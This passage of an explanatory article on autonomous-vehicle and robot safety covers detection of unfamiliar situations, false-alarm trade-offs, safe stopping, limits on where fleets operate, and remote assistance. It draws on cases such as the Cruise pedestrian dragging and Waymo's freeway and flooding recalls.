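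## Noticing an unfamiliar situation and stopping safely

A car can't stop for an unfamiliar situation, or ask anyone about it, unless its software registers that something is unusual. If it mistakes a road worker's sign for a fixed one, for example, it won't call for help. Some limits that a company sets beforehand, such as keeping its cars off freeways, work without such detection, but every way of routing around a situation at run time depends on it. Koopman considers the detection problem far from solved, because machine learning tends to be over-confident on cases missing from its training.

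Engineers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes three reasons a car built for Europe could fail to recognize a traffic sign. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall score. A check on the car's location would rule out the Chinese sign, and a comparison with the training data might flag the rare one. Neither check would flag the third sign, because it is in both the domain and the data.

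### What a detector can measure

The easiest way to detect an unfamiliar situation is to check the model's own confidence. Most models attach a probability to each answer, and a model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often it is right. For example, answers given with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still perform poorly on rare cases. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, trained a small language model to label what nearby vehicles were about to do. On 4,000 test examples, its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. But merging and yielding were the two rarest labels in its training data, and it recognised only 23% of merging vehicles and 5% of yielding ones, though the test included few of either. Calibration can also worsen when conditions differ from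 those of the test.

Disagreement among models is another signal. Developers can train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models will usually agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree otherwise. This takes several times the computation, and the models can still all make the same mistake. If the data contain only fixed stop signs, all of them may confidently treat the worker's sign as fixed.

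A method that needs less computation compares one model's successive plans. A robot usually makes a new plan before it has finished the old one, so the two overlap, and a sharp change between them suggests that something is wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor that checks for such changes. The monitor also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing, because a robot's plans can be consistent even when it is making no progress.

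Detectors can also measure how far an input is from the training data. A common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on ordinary driving, it reconstructs familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene. This works well for snow or smoke, which change the whole image, but much less well for the worker's sign, because the base of a pole takes up only a few pixels.

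All these methods produce a score and need a threshold above which it triggers an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from a sample of earlier runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score in each of these runs and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has about a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, however the scores are distributed. Scores can vary naturally during a task, so *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold that changes over time.

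When all the calibration runs are successful, this method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. If the score doesn't rise in an unfamiliar situation, no threshold will help. The limit on false alarms also depends on conditions staying the same, which they don't in rare situations.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a real robot arm facing new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. It reports F1, a score out of 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With one of the two control models, an existing detector scored 0.41. Training and calibrating it on deliberately altered scenes raised this to 0.54. An alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. With the other control model,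 the improved detector scored 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77.

A robot that always stops is useless, so the comparison partly shows how misleading F1 can be when failures are common. The scores are also averages over nine thresholds, and the best threshold would score higher. But a developer must choose the threshold before knowing how conditions will change.

### Answering fewer cases

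In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above some threshold and leaves the other cases to a human or a fallback. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on the cases it answers, but the model answers fewer cases.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. If it declines the 100 cases with the lowest confidence, and these include 30 of the errors, it answers 90% of the cases with an error rate of 2.2%. Declining another 200 might remove only 10 more errors, leaving an error rate of 1.4% on 70% of the cases. The last 10 errors are the ones the model makes confidently. If it is over-confident in rare situations, many of these errors will come from those situations. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, declining cases wouldn't lower the error rate.

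The benefit also depends on what the system does after the model declines to answer. Xu and Sankar used their model's labels to block a car's planned manoeuvre when it conflicted with what another vehicle seemed to intend. At first they counted the answer "uncertain" as half a conflict, and the system intervened wrongly nine times in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving, or 1.54 times a minute. When they treated that answer as an abstention, the rate fell to 0.341 a minute, still about 20 an hour. The new version also kept the car on the road in a replay of a real accident. But uncertainty alone could no longer block a manoeuvre, so the system might do nothing in a situation the model couldn't interpret.

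### When one decision in ten thousand is unfamiliar

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose a machine makes a million decisions, of which 100 involve an unfamiliar situation. Its detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar | 9,999 | 989,901 |

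The detector misses 5 unfamiliar situations and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 106 is genuine. If a car makes one decision a second, it will raise an alarm every 99 seconds on average. False alarms often come in clusters, though, so there would be fewer separate interruptions. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500, without the detector missing any more unfamiliar situations.

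If two detectors made independent errors and the car reacted only when both raised an alarm, they would catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar situations and raise only about 100 false alarms. But low sun or a dirty camera can easily disrupt both detectors at once. The robot monitor in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) instead raises an alarm if either of its two detectors does, which catches more failures but also produces more false alarms.

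Waiting for several odd readings in a row also reduces false alarms, but *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that stricter control of false alarms often means slower detection. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres during each second of delay.

Recent driving monitors perform much worse than the one in this example. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested several on 100 plans from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators had judged 9 of the plans unsafe.

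| What the monitor checks | Unsafe plans flagged, out of 9 | False alarms, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the path matches the written explanation | 7 | 18 |
| Whether other road users are within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |
| Whether the image is unfamiliar (first autoencoder) | 3 | 16 |
| Whether the image is unfamiliar (second autoencoder) | 0 | 3 |

The top row shows the best version, in which Claude Opus 5.5 compared the explanation with the path and a lane map. It raised false alarms on 20% of safe plans, which would mean nearly 200,000 false alarms in a million decisions. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rate could be much lower in ordinary driving.

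The test was easier than real driving in another respect. Yu and colleagues started with 150 plans and removed 50 whose explanations were unreliable, usually because they misdescribed the scene. A car would have no human to remove such plans. The best monitor also did worse on 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes. It flagged 7 of them, while one autoencoder flagged 1 and the other flagged 2.

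The autoencoders' poor results are not surprising, because whether an image is unfamiliar doesn't determine whether the car's plan is safe. A car can plan badly on an ordinary street and well in a snowstorm. To prevent crashes, a developer therefore needs a way to check the plan itself, as well as a detector of unfamiliar scenes.

### Slowing, stopping and pulling over

After an alarm, the machine needs a response that doesn't depend on the part that may be wrong. Many designs switch to a simpler backup controller, which engineers can test more thoroughly than the main planner. The backup is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the planner, though it may still rely on the same cameras or map.

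Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, had five levels of response to malfunctions, according to an investigation report it commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). After a harmless fault, the car finished its shift. After a tolerable one, it completed its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returned for repair. After a more serious one, it pulled over. If the main driving system partly failed, a backup system slowed the car gradually and steered it away from places such as intersections. If the main system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

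These levels work best for faults a car can check for directly. In an unfamiliar situation, every component may be working as designed, so the car may have no fault to report.

Slowing down is often the best first response to a doubtful alarm. It gives the software more time, makes any collision less severe, and does little harm if the alarm is false. A car can stop in its lane with hardly any understanding of its surroundings, but other vehicles may hit it or be unable to pass. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to find a free space and know what is beside and beneath it. So the safest place to stop may take the most skill to reach, just when there is most reason to doubt the car's judgement. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" need not be the option with the least risk, despite its name.

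### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crossing against the signal. She walked across the lane of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car was travelling at about 19 miles per hour and had barely started to brake when it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath it 1.8 seconds after the impact.

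For Cruise's investigation, the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what happened next. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to locate collisions had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side collision the software tried to pull the car over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and looked for another.

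The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, according to Koopman's timeline, but the car was already moving by then.

A simple check on the wheels ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned much more than the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never detected that a person was trapped, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

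Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman argues that it could have stopped in time by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Neither excuses the car for moving again after the collision. Exponent says an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on, and Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision.

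Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so Cruise could easily have tested for years without encountering this situation. A rule to stay still after hitting a person until a human had checked would have prevented the dragging, even if the software didn't recognise the exact situation. Cruise's remedy for 950 driving systems was an update that would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

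Koopman suggests that Cruise might not have wanted such a rule because it had already faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

### In the way of emergency crews

A stationary car can also do harm. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes San Francisco Fire Department memos that record at least 68 cases in which Cruise and Waymo cars interfered with emergency crews or otherwise alarmed them. Several cars blocked narrow roads. One memo concerned a person who died after a crash, but two emergency physicians told the outlet that a one-minute delay was unlikely to have made a difference to someone so badly hurt.

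More recent cases mostly involve Waymo, which has far more cars on the road. Officials cited by the AI Incident Database said that up to five Waymo cars blocked crews responding to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) describes the delay to ambulances as brief. At a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a Waymo car blocked crews for more than three minutes while a remote employee asked for an officer's identification, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026).

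There is no complete count of these incidents. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of Waymo incidents, but that total combines obstructed crews with cars that entered roadworks or floods or failed to yield to pedestrians. TechCrunch found at least six cases through March 2026 in which emergency workers had to take control of a Waymo car themselves, according to *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* and a related article, both on the site Live in the Future.

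The figure of 50,000 weekly encounters comes from a Waymo spokesperson and covers California alone. At that rate, a hundred serious obstructions a year would be one in 26,000 encounters. But an ambulance passing on a clear road probably counts as an encounter, and it is much easier to handle than a street full of hoses and parked fire engines. The average is therefore a poor guide to how cars behave at the scene of an emergency.

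In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency did not accept that such scenes are rare edge cases, and Waymo's figure supports this, at least for encounters with emergency vehicles. Developers therefore had warning of these scenes, though the scenes may still vary so much that many are new to the software.

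Self-driving cars haven't improved steadily with experience either. San Francisco officials told NHTSA in a private meeting that they were seeing "backsliding" after earlier progress, according to AI Directory. The consequences are worse when many cars stop together, as they did during a San Francisco power cut described in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026).

### The cost of stopping

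The more harm a stop causes, the fewer false alarms are acceptable. In the earlier example, one alarm in 106 is genuine, so stopping for every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping for a genuine one prevents more than 106 times as much harm as a stop causes. A delivery robot on a wide pavement might easily meet this condition, because a stop delays it by a few seconds.

A self-driving car on a freeway might not be able to stop safely in its lane. A driver approaching at 65 miles per hour who looks away for two seconds travels nearly 60 metres, possibly towards the stopped car. Slowing gradually and leaving at the next exit is safer if the car can still drive well enough. An immediate stop is usually much less dangerous on a quiet residential street.

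Robots also differ in how safely they can stop. An arm bolted to a bench can lock its joints and hold still, which is safe unless it is gripping someone's hand or holding a pan over a flame. A humanoid has to balance constantly, so cutting its power makes it fall, perhaps onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect. Crouching or sitting down first would be safer, but this takes time and a working controller, and a faulty controller may be the reason for the stop.

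A software agent can halt harmlessly while reading files, but not always while making a change. Suppose it is moving customer accounts to a new database and deleting each original as it goes. If it halts halfway, neither database is complete. Engineers can prevent this by grouping the changes into a transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. They can't do the same for an email or a payment to another company. If the agent pays a supplier and halts before recording the payment, whoever resumes the task may pay again.

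## Restricting where and when a system operates

A self-driving car whose operational design domain excludes freeways never has to find a safe place to stop on one. Similarly, a factory can fence off a robot arm so that nobody walks within its reach, and a company can deny a software agent permission to make payments. The limits on self-driving vehicles are the best documented.

### What a limit removes

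Limiting where and when a system operates removes some kinds of situation from the sum that gives the missing mass. A fleet that stays off freeways doesn't need to handle a wrong-way driver at 65 miles per hour, however often such drivers appear. A limit that excludes half of the surprises per mile works on the day the company imposes it, whereas halving them through experience takes about a hundred times more experience if the tail is heavy (a = 1.2).

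The benefit of a restriction depends on how concentrated surprises are in the driving it excludes. Suppose a fleet has 100 surprises per million miles, and freeways account for 10% of the miles but 40% of the surprises. Without freeways, 60 surprises remain in 900,000 miles, or about 67 per million. The fleet drives a tenth fewer miles, and its surprise rate falls by a third. If freeways had accounted for 10% of the surprises, the rate wouldn't have changed.

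Restrictions also move some of the risk elsewhere, since a passenger who can't take the freeway may travel on city streets instead, where there are more junctions and pedestrians. And the company stops gaining experience on the roads its fleet avoids, unless it keeps testing there with a human at the wheel.

### Keeping a car inside its limits

Limits on place are the easiest to enforce. Engineers mark roads as off limits on the map that the car uses to plan its route, and the dispatch system refuses trips that start or end outside the service area. It can also refuse trips outside permitted hours. The company can check all of this before a trip begins, so these limits hardly depend on what the car's sensors detect.

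Weather is harder because it can change during a trip, and a city forecast doesn't show which underpass will flood. Temporary closures are harder still. A road authority may announce roadworks days ahead, but the crew might close a different lane, and a burst water main can close a road without warning. Where the company has no advance information, the car has to detect the closure itself, so the restriction is only as reliable as the car's perception.

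Governments set limits through permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves a domain for each company, and a map from the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, shows where Waymo may operate in Northern California. To deploy driverless cars, a manufacturer must certify to the DMV that it has tested them for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. This is a weak test for rare situations. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 17,000 miles, while Waymo's school-bus citations came about once in 1.2 million miles.

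Under California rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can also temporarily close the area around an incident to driverless cars, and any already inside must leave. A car can obey such an order without understanding hoses, flares or hand signals, as long as an official has time to issue it and the company passes it on quickly.

### From one suburb to 15 metropolitan areas

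Waymo has widened its domain in steps. Automotive Fleet reported in 2018 that its executives planned to begin driverless testing in California "in a limited territory" and to expand as they gained confidence. In October 2020 the company opened a fully driverless service to the public in about 50 square miles around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. It opened to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 and expanded to Austin and Atlanta in 2025. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

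A robotaxi company's permit usually covers a larger area than the company serves. Until November 2025, Waymo's California permit covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and little more than the city of Los Angeles in the south. The DMV then approved a much larger area, but Waymo gave no timetable for using it, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The approval covered driving at any hour, in rain and fog, and on freeways at all posted speeds (Villpress' *Waymo Wins Major Approval to Expand Driverless Services Across California*). Waymo decides where its cars go within those limits.

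It has been more cautious about types of road than about cities. Potter lists only five areas with freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Each expansion can raise the missing mass again. Suppose that 0.1% of situations are new to the cars in the old area and 1% in the new one. If the new area accounts for a tenth of the driving, the overall figure rises to 0.19%, almost double. A fleet can therefore encounter new situations more often even while it improves in every city it already serves. Starting with a few cars in each new area keeps the increase small.

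### Trucks on fixed routes

Driverless trucking began with a much narrower domain. Aurora, an American company, started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, at first only by day and in good weather. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though it said the observer didn't drive. It added night driving that summer and a route between Fort Worth and El Paso in the autumn.

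A truck that drives the same 240 miles every day soon encounters every junction and bridge on its route but little else, so its mileage is weaker evidence about other roads. California's new truck rules partly reflect this. A company must complete a million test miles before deployment, half of them driverless, and may count up to 400,000 miles from other states only if the operating domain there was comparable (CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). The state previously banned driverless heavy trucks altogether (FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*).

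The rules also keep these trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach their operating domain, because the California DMV wants to avoid detours through residential areas. This is little burden for a freight company, which can build its terminals beside the freeway. But its trucks still need the freeway, and even on a fixed route they can meet a lane that a crew closed an hour ago. Waymo's freeway service had trouble with closed lanes.

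### Flooded roads

Waymo's flooding recall shows how quickly a company can tighten a limit on where and when its cars operate. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and flagged it as possibly too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove in.

Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). All 3,791 affected cars were under the new limits within hours. A software fix for the same fault would have required engineers to find the cause, change the car's behaviour and test the result.

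Waymo called this an interim remedy and told NHTSA it was developing a final one. In May the agency acknowledged the recall and required an amended report describing the final remedy (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)). Waymo doesn't appear to have announced one in the seven months since.

A limit may be temporary, while the developer works on a fix, or permanent, because the developer has decided that covering the situation isn't worthwhile. Outsiders can find it difficult to tell which, because both kinds keep the car away from the water, and a temporary limit looks more like a permanent one the longer it lasts. The best evidence that a limit is temporary is continuing work on the excluded situation, with some test for lifting the limit. Waymo's statement to NHTSA is evidence of continuing work, but the company has published no such test for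 floods.

The April limits also applied only to faster roads. *Waymo Doesn't Do Freeways, Can't Drive In The Rain* (Binkowski, 2026) links to an Engadget report that Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets. Most of the city's streets are slow, so the April limits may not have covered them. Pausing a whole city's service is a less targeted version of the same response, and it leaves passengers without a ride in a storm, when many would most want one.

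### Closed freeway lanes

For years the industry expected freeways to be easier than cities because they have no jaywalkers or left turns across oncoming traffic, according to the journalist Andrew Hawkins, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of testing.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise a ramp-closure sign and drove past it into planned roadworks. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on its cars' ability to recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. One passenger wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops", in a post reproduced in Barmann (2026), *Waymos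 Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Speed probably makes the second error more likely. On a city street, a car that faces two possible hazards can often slow to a crawl while it gathers information. At 65 miles per hour it travels 29 metres a second, and stopping in its lane is dangerous too, so it may have to choose between the hazards immediately.

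Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo updated their software between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising freeway roadworks, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in a work zone. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the restart of passenger trips on 29 July, so Waymo may have driven on freeways without passengers in between.

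Only part of this remedy aimed to cover the situation. Waymo also routed around it by changing its operations to keep cars away from planned roadworks and making more remote assistance available for any car that entered them. If incursions had stopped after June, nobody outside the company could have told whether the cars had learned to handle closures or had met fewer of them.

### A police traffic break and a ban

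Waymo counted eight more incursions into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car came up behind a police traffic break, in which one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, usually so that a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Hogan (*Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*) had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time. Hogan notes that a car that gets past the police could reach people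 working on a road they believe is closed.

On 6 November, Waymo also updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones.

California's DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. On 19 November it filed the recall of 4,488 cars. At the end of the month it was still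 working on a remedy and was testing its cars on freeways only with trained specialists at the wheel. This testing suggests that Waymo intends the limit to be temporary.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and it says the same of all 11 closed-lane events in the autumn. A car that enters a work zone slowly and avoids everyone does far less harm than one that hits a worker. But 11 events are too few to show that collisions are rare, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a collision in as many as about one incursion in four. Waymo also points to its low crash rate, but the human benchmark for that comparison leaves out freeways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cars are safe on them.

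### Slow progress or a failed repair?

Hogan expects Waymo to learn the social side of driving "recall by recall". On this view, "closed freeway lane" covers many situations, and each repair handles a few more of them. The filings give this some support, since the Phoenix cars missed signs on ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones from the next lane. Crews also close lanes in many other conditions, such as at night, round a bend or with lorries hiding half the cones. Waymo also needed more than one repair to its handling of school buses, and has since gone eight months without a citation for passing one.

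In the DMV's view, the cars kept entering work zones despite Waymo's corrective actions, which suggests that the same situation recurred after the fixes. The timing fits this view better. Waymo's filings list 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The company had made three rounds of changes by then, and the last three incursions came only three days after the latest round.

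The June repair may have helped despite the similar totals. The fleet probably drove a different number of freeway miles in the two periods, and Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars met and avoided. If they met 1,000 in the autumn, they failed at about 1% of them, compared with about one in 9,000 if they met 100,000. The incursions also came in groups. The three cars on Route 101 ran the same software and entered the same closure, so they count as one independent failure. Their incursions also show a gap in enforcement, since an operator that noticed the first one quickly could have closed that stretch to the rest of the fleet.

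Li and colleagues' rule counts a failure as new if earlier fixes wouldn't have prevented it. That doesn't help here, because the autumn incursions would count as new even if the June repair was simply a bad one. Waymo could test the repair by replaying the autumn recordings through the software from before June. If the old software entered many closures that the new software avoids, the repair was real but incomplete. Until the company publishes such a comparison, an incomplete repair seems more likely than a run of unrelated situations, because every incursion broke the same simple rule against driving into a closed part of the road.

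Waymo's cars had not covered closed freeway lanes by November 2026. They handled some, but a regulator found the failure rate unacceptable, and Waymo went back to routing its cars around the rest.

### Officers directing traffic

The second recall Waymo filed on 19 November concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver would remember that the officer was still there. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

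Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. It could not avoid officers directing traffic as easily as it could avoid freeways. Officers do this after crashes, outside stadiums and wherever traffic lights lose power, so Waymo cannot keep its cars away from them with a map or timetable, and an emergency zone helps only if somebody declares it in time. A car that meets an officer inside its operating domain has to understand the officer's signals itself or ask a human.

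## Asking a remote human for help

*Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) describes one request from start to finish. A driverless car comes to roadworks where a line of cones narrows two lanes to one. Some cones are out of line and others have fallen over, so the software has little confidence about which lane is open. The car slows down, moves to the side of its lane if possible, and sends its sensor data to a remote employee. The employee studies the scene and replies that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The software checks this reply against the car's own sensor data. If the left lane looks clear, the car drives on. Otherwise it can ask again or stay where it is.

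At Waymo, the employee gets live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to TechYes. The recordings can help when the important clue is no longer in view, such as a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier. Many requests are routine, such as checking whether a car is clean.

The vehicle also needs a fallback if nobody replies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that an Aurora truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Markey had asked seven developers in February 2026 about their remote staff, and their replies are the best public evidence of how these services work.

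### Advising a car or driving it

All of this is remote assistance, in which the car keeps control of its own movement. Waymo, Aurora and May Mobility told Senator Edward J. Markey that their staff don't drive the vehicles, and Miller describes Zoox's model as similar to Waymo's. Other companies also use teleoperation, in which remote staff can drive the car. Miller lists two Chinese operators that do this, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide. Tesla's staff can also drive its cars remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry from Markey's office.

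Waymo's one exception is that specially trained staff can prompt a stuck car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour and a fixed steering angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this function outside training, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

Delay matters much more for teleoperation. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4 metres at 30 miles per hour and 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour, still enough to hit something in a tight space. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for staff abroad, which hardly matters when the car is standing still.

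By September 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes to NHTSA in which a remote operator was driving, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*:

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
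| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

The three most recent crashes only damaged property. Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports only cover collisions. Tesla doesn't publish the total number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they end in one.

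The five crashes make up 14% of the 36 robotaxi incidents Tesla has reported. Remote operators almost certainly drive far less than 14% of the miles, so they probably crash much more often per mile than the software does. This is partly because they take over in difficult places. In Dallas, for example, the car was wedged between a concrete mixer and the SUV. A fairer comparison would be with a person driving out of the same gap from inside the car, who could look around and feel the wheels touch a kerb.

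### Four conditions for safe help

Koopman considers remote staff essential for robotaxis and sets four conditions for relying on them safely. The car must detect when it needs help, which is difficult because its software may assign high confidence to a wrong judgment. The person must understand the situation, including what led up to it. The person also needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Finally, the company must keep human mistakes rare, because the car can't catch them all.

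Remote help is too slow for many emergencies. Koopman (2025) suggests in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that ten seconds may be enough for someone who is ready to take over on an empty highway, but that someone who joins mid-crisis may need 45 seconds or a minute. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 600 metres in 45 seconds. A remote human can therefore seldom prevent a crash that is already developing, so the car has to reach a reasonably safe state by itself first. In the Cruise crash, for example, the remote staff connected too late to stop the car from dragging the pedestrian.

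### A wrong answer in Austin

The fourth condition failed in Austin on 12 January 2026, in a case the NTSB is investigating. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up students with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then overtook the bus.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed, but nobody crashed.

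The car behaved correctly until it received the employee's answer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asks whether the employee had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. But the employee worked in Michigan, and Waymo's typical delay of 150 milliseconds is far too short to explain the mistake. A still image could show a flashing light while it is dark and mislead someone who overlooked the stop arms, but the NTSB hasn't described what the employee saw.

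Asking a human improves a decision only if the human is wrong less often than the car. Suppose a car's best guess is right 95% of the time when it is unsure about a bus. An employee who is right 99% of the time cuts the errors from five in a hundred to one. But an employee who is right only 93% of the time, perhaps because of pressure to answer quickly, increases them to seven.

The two possible errors also differ in severity. If the car waits unnecessarily, its passengers lose a minute or so, but if it drives on wrongly, it might hit a child. A developer could therefore require the car to wait unless its software and the employee both classify the signals as off. But if the software is wrong, the car might then wait behind a parked bus indefinitely, when an employee could have sent it on its way.

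### The case that this is only advice

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) sets out the industry's position. The company's staff answer specific questions from the car rather than monitoring it continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

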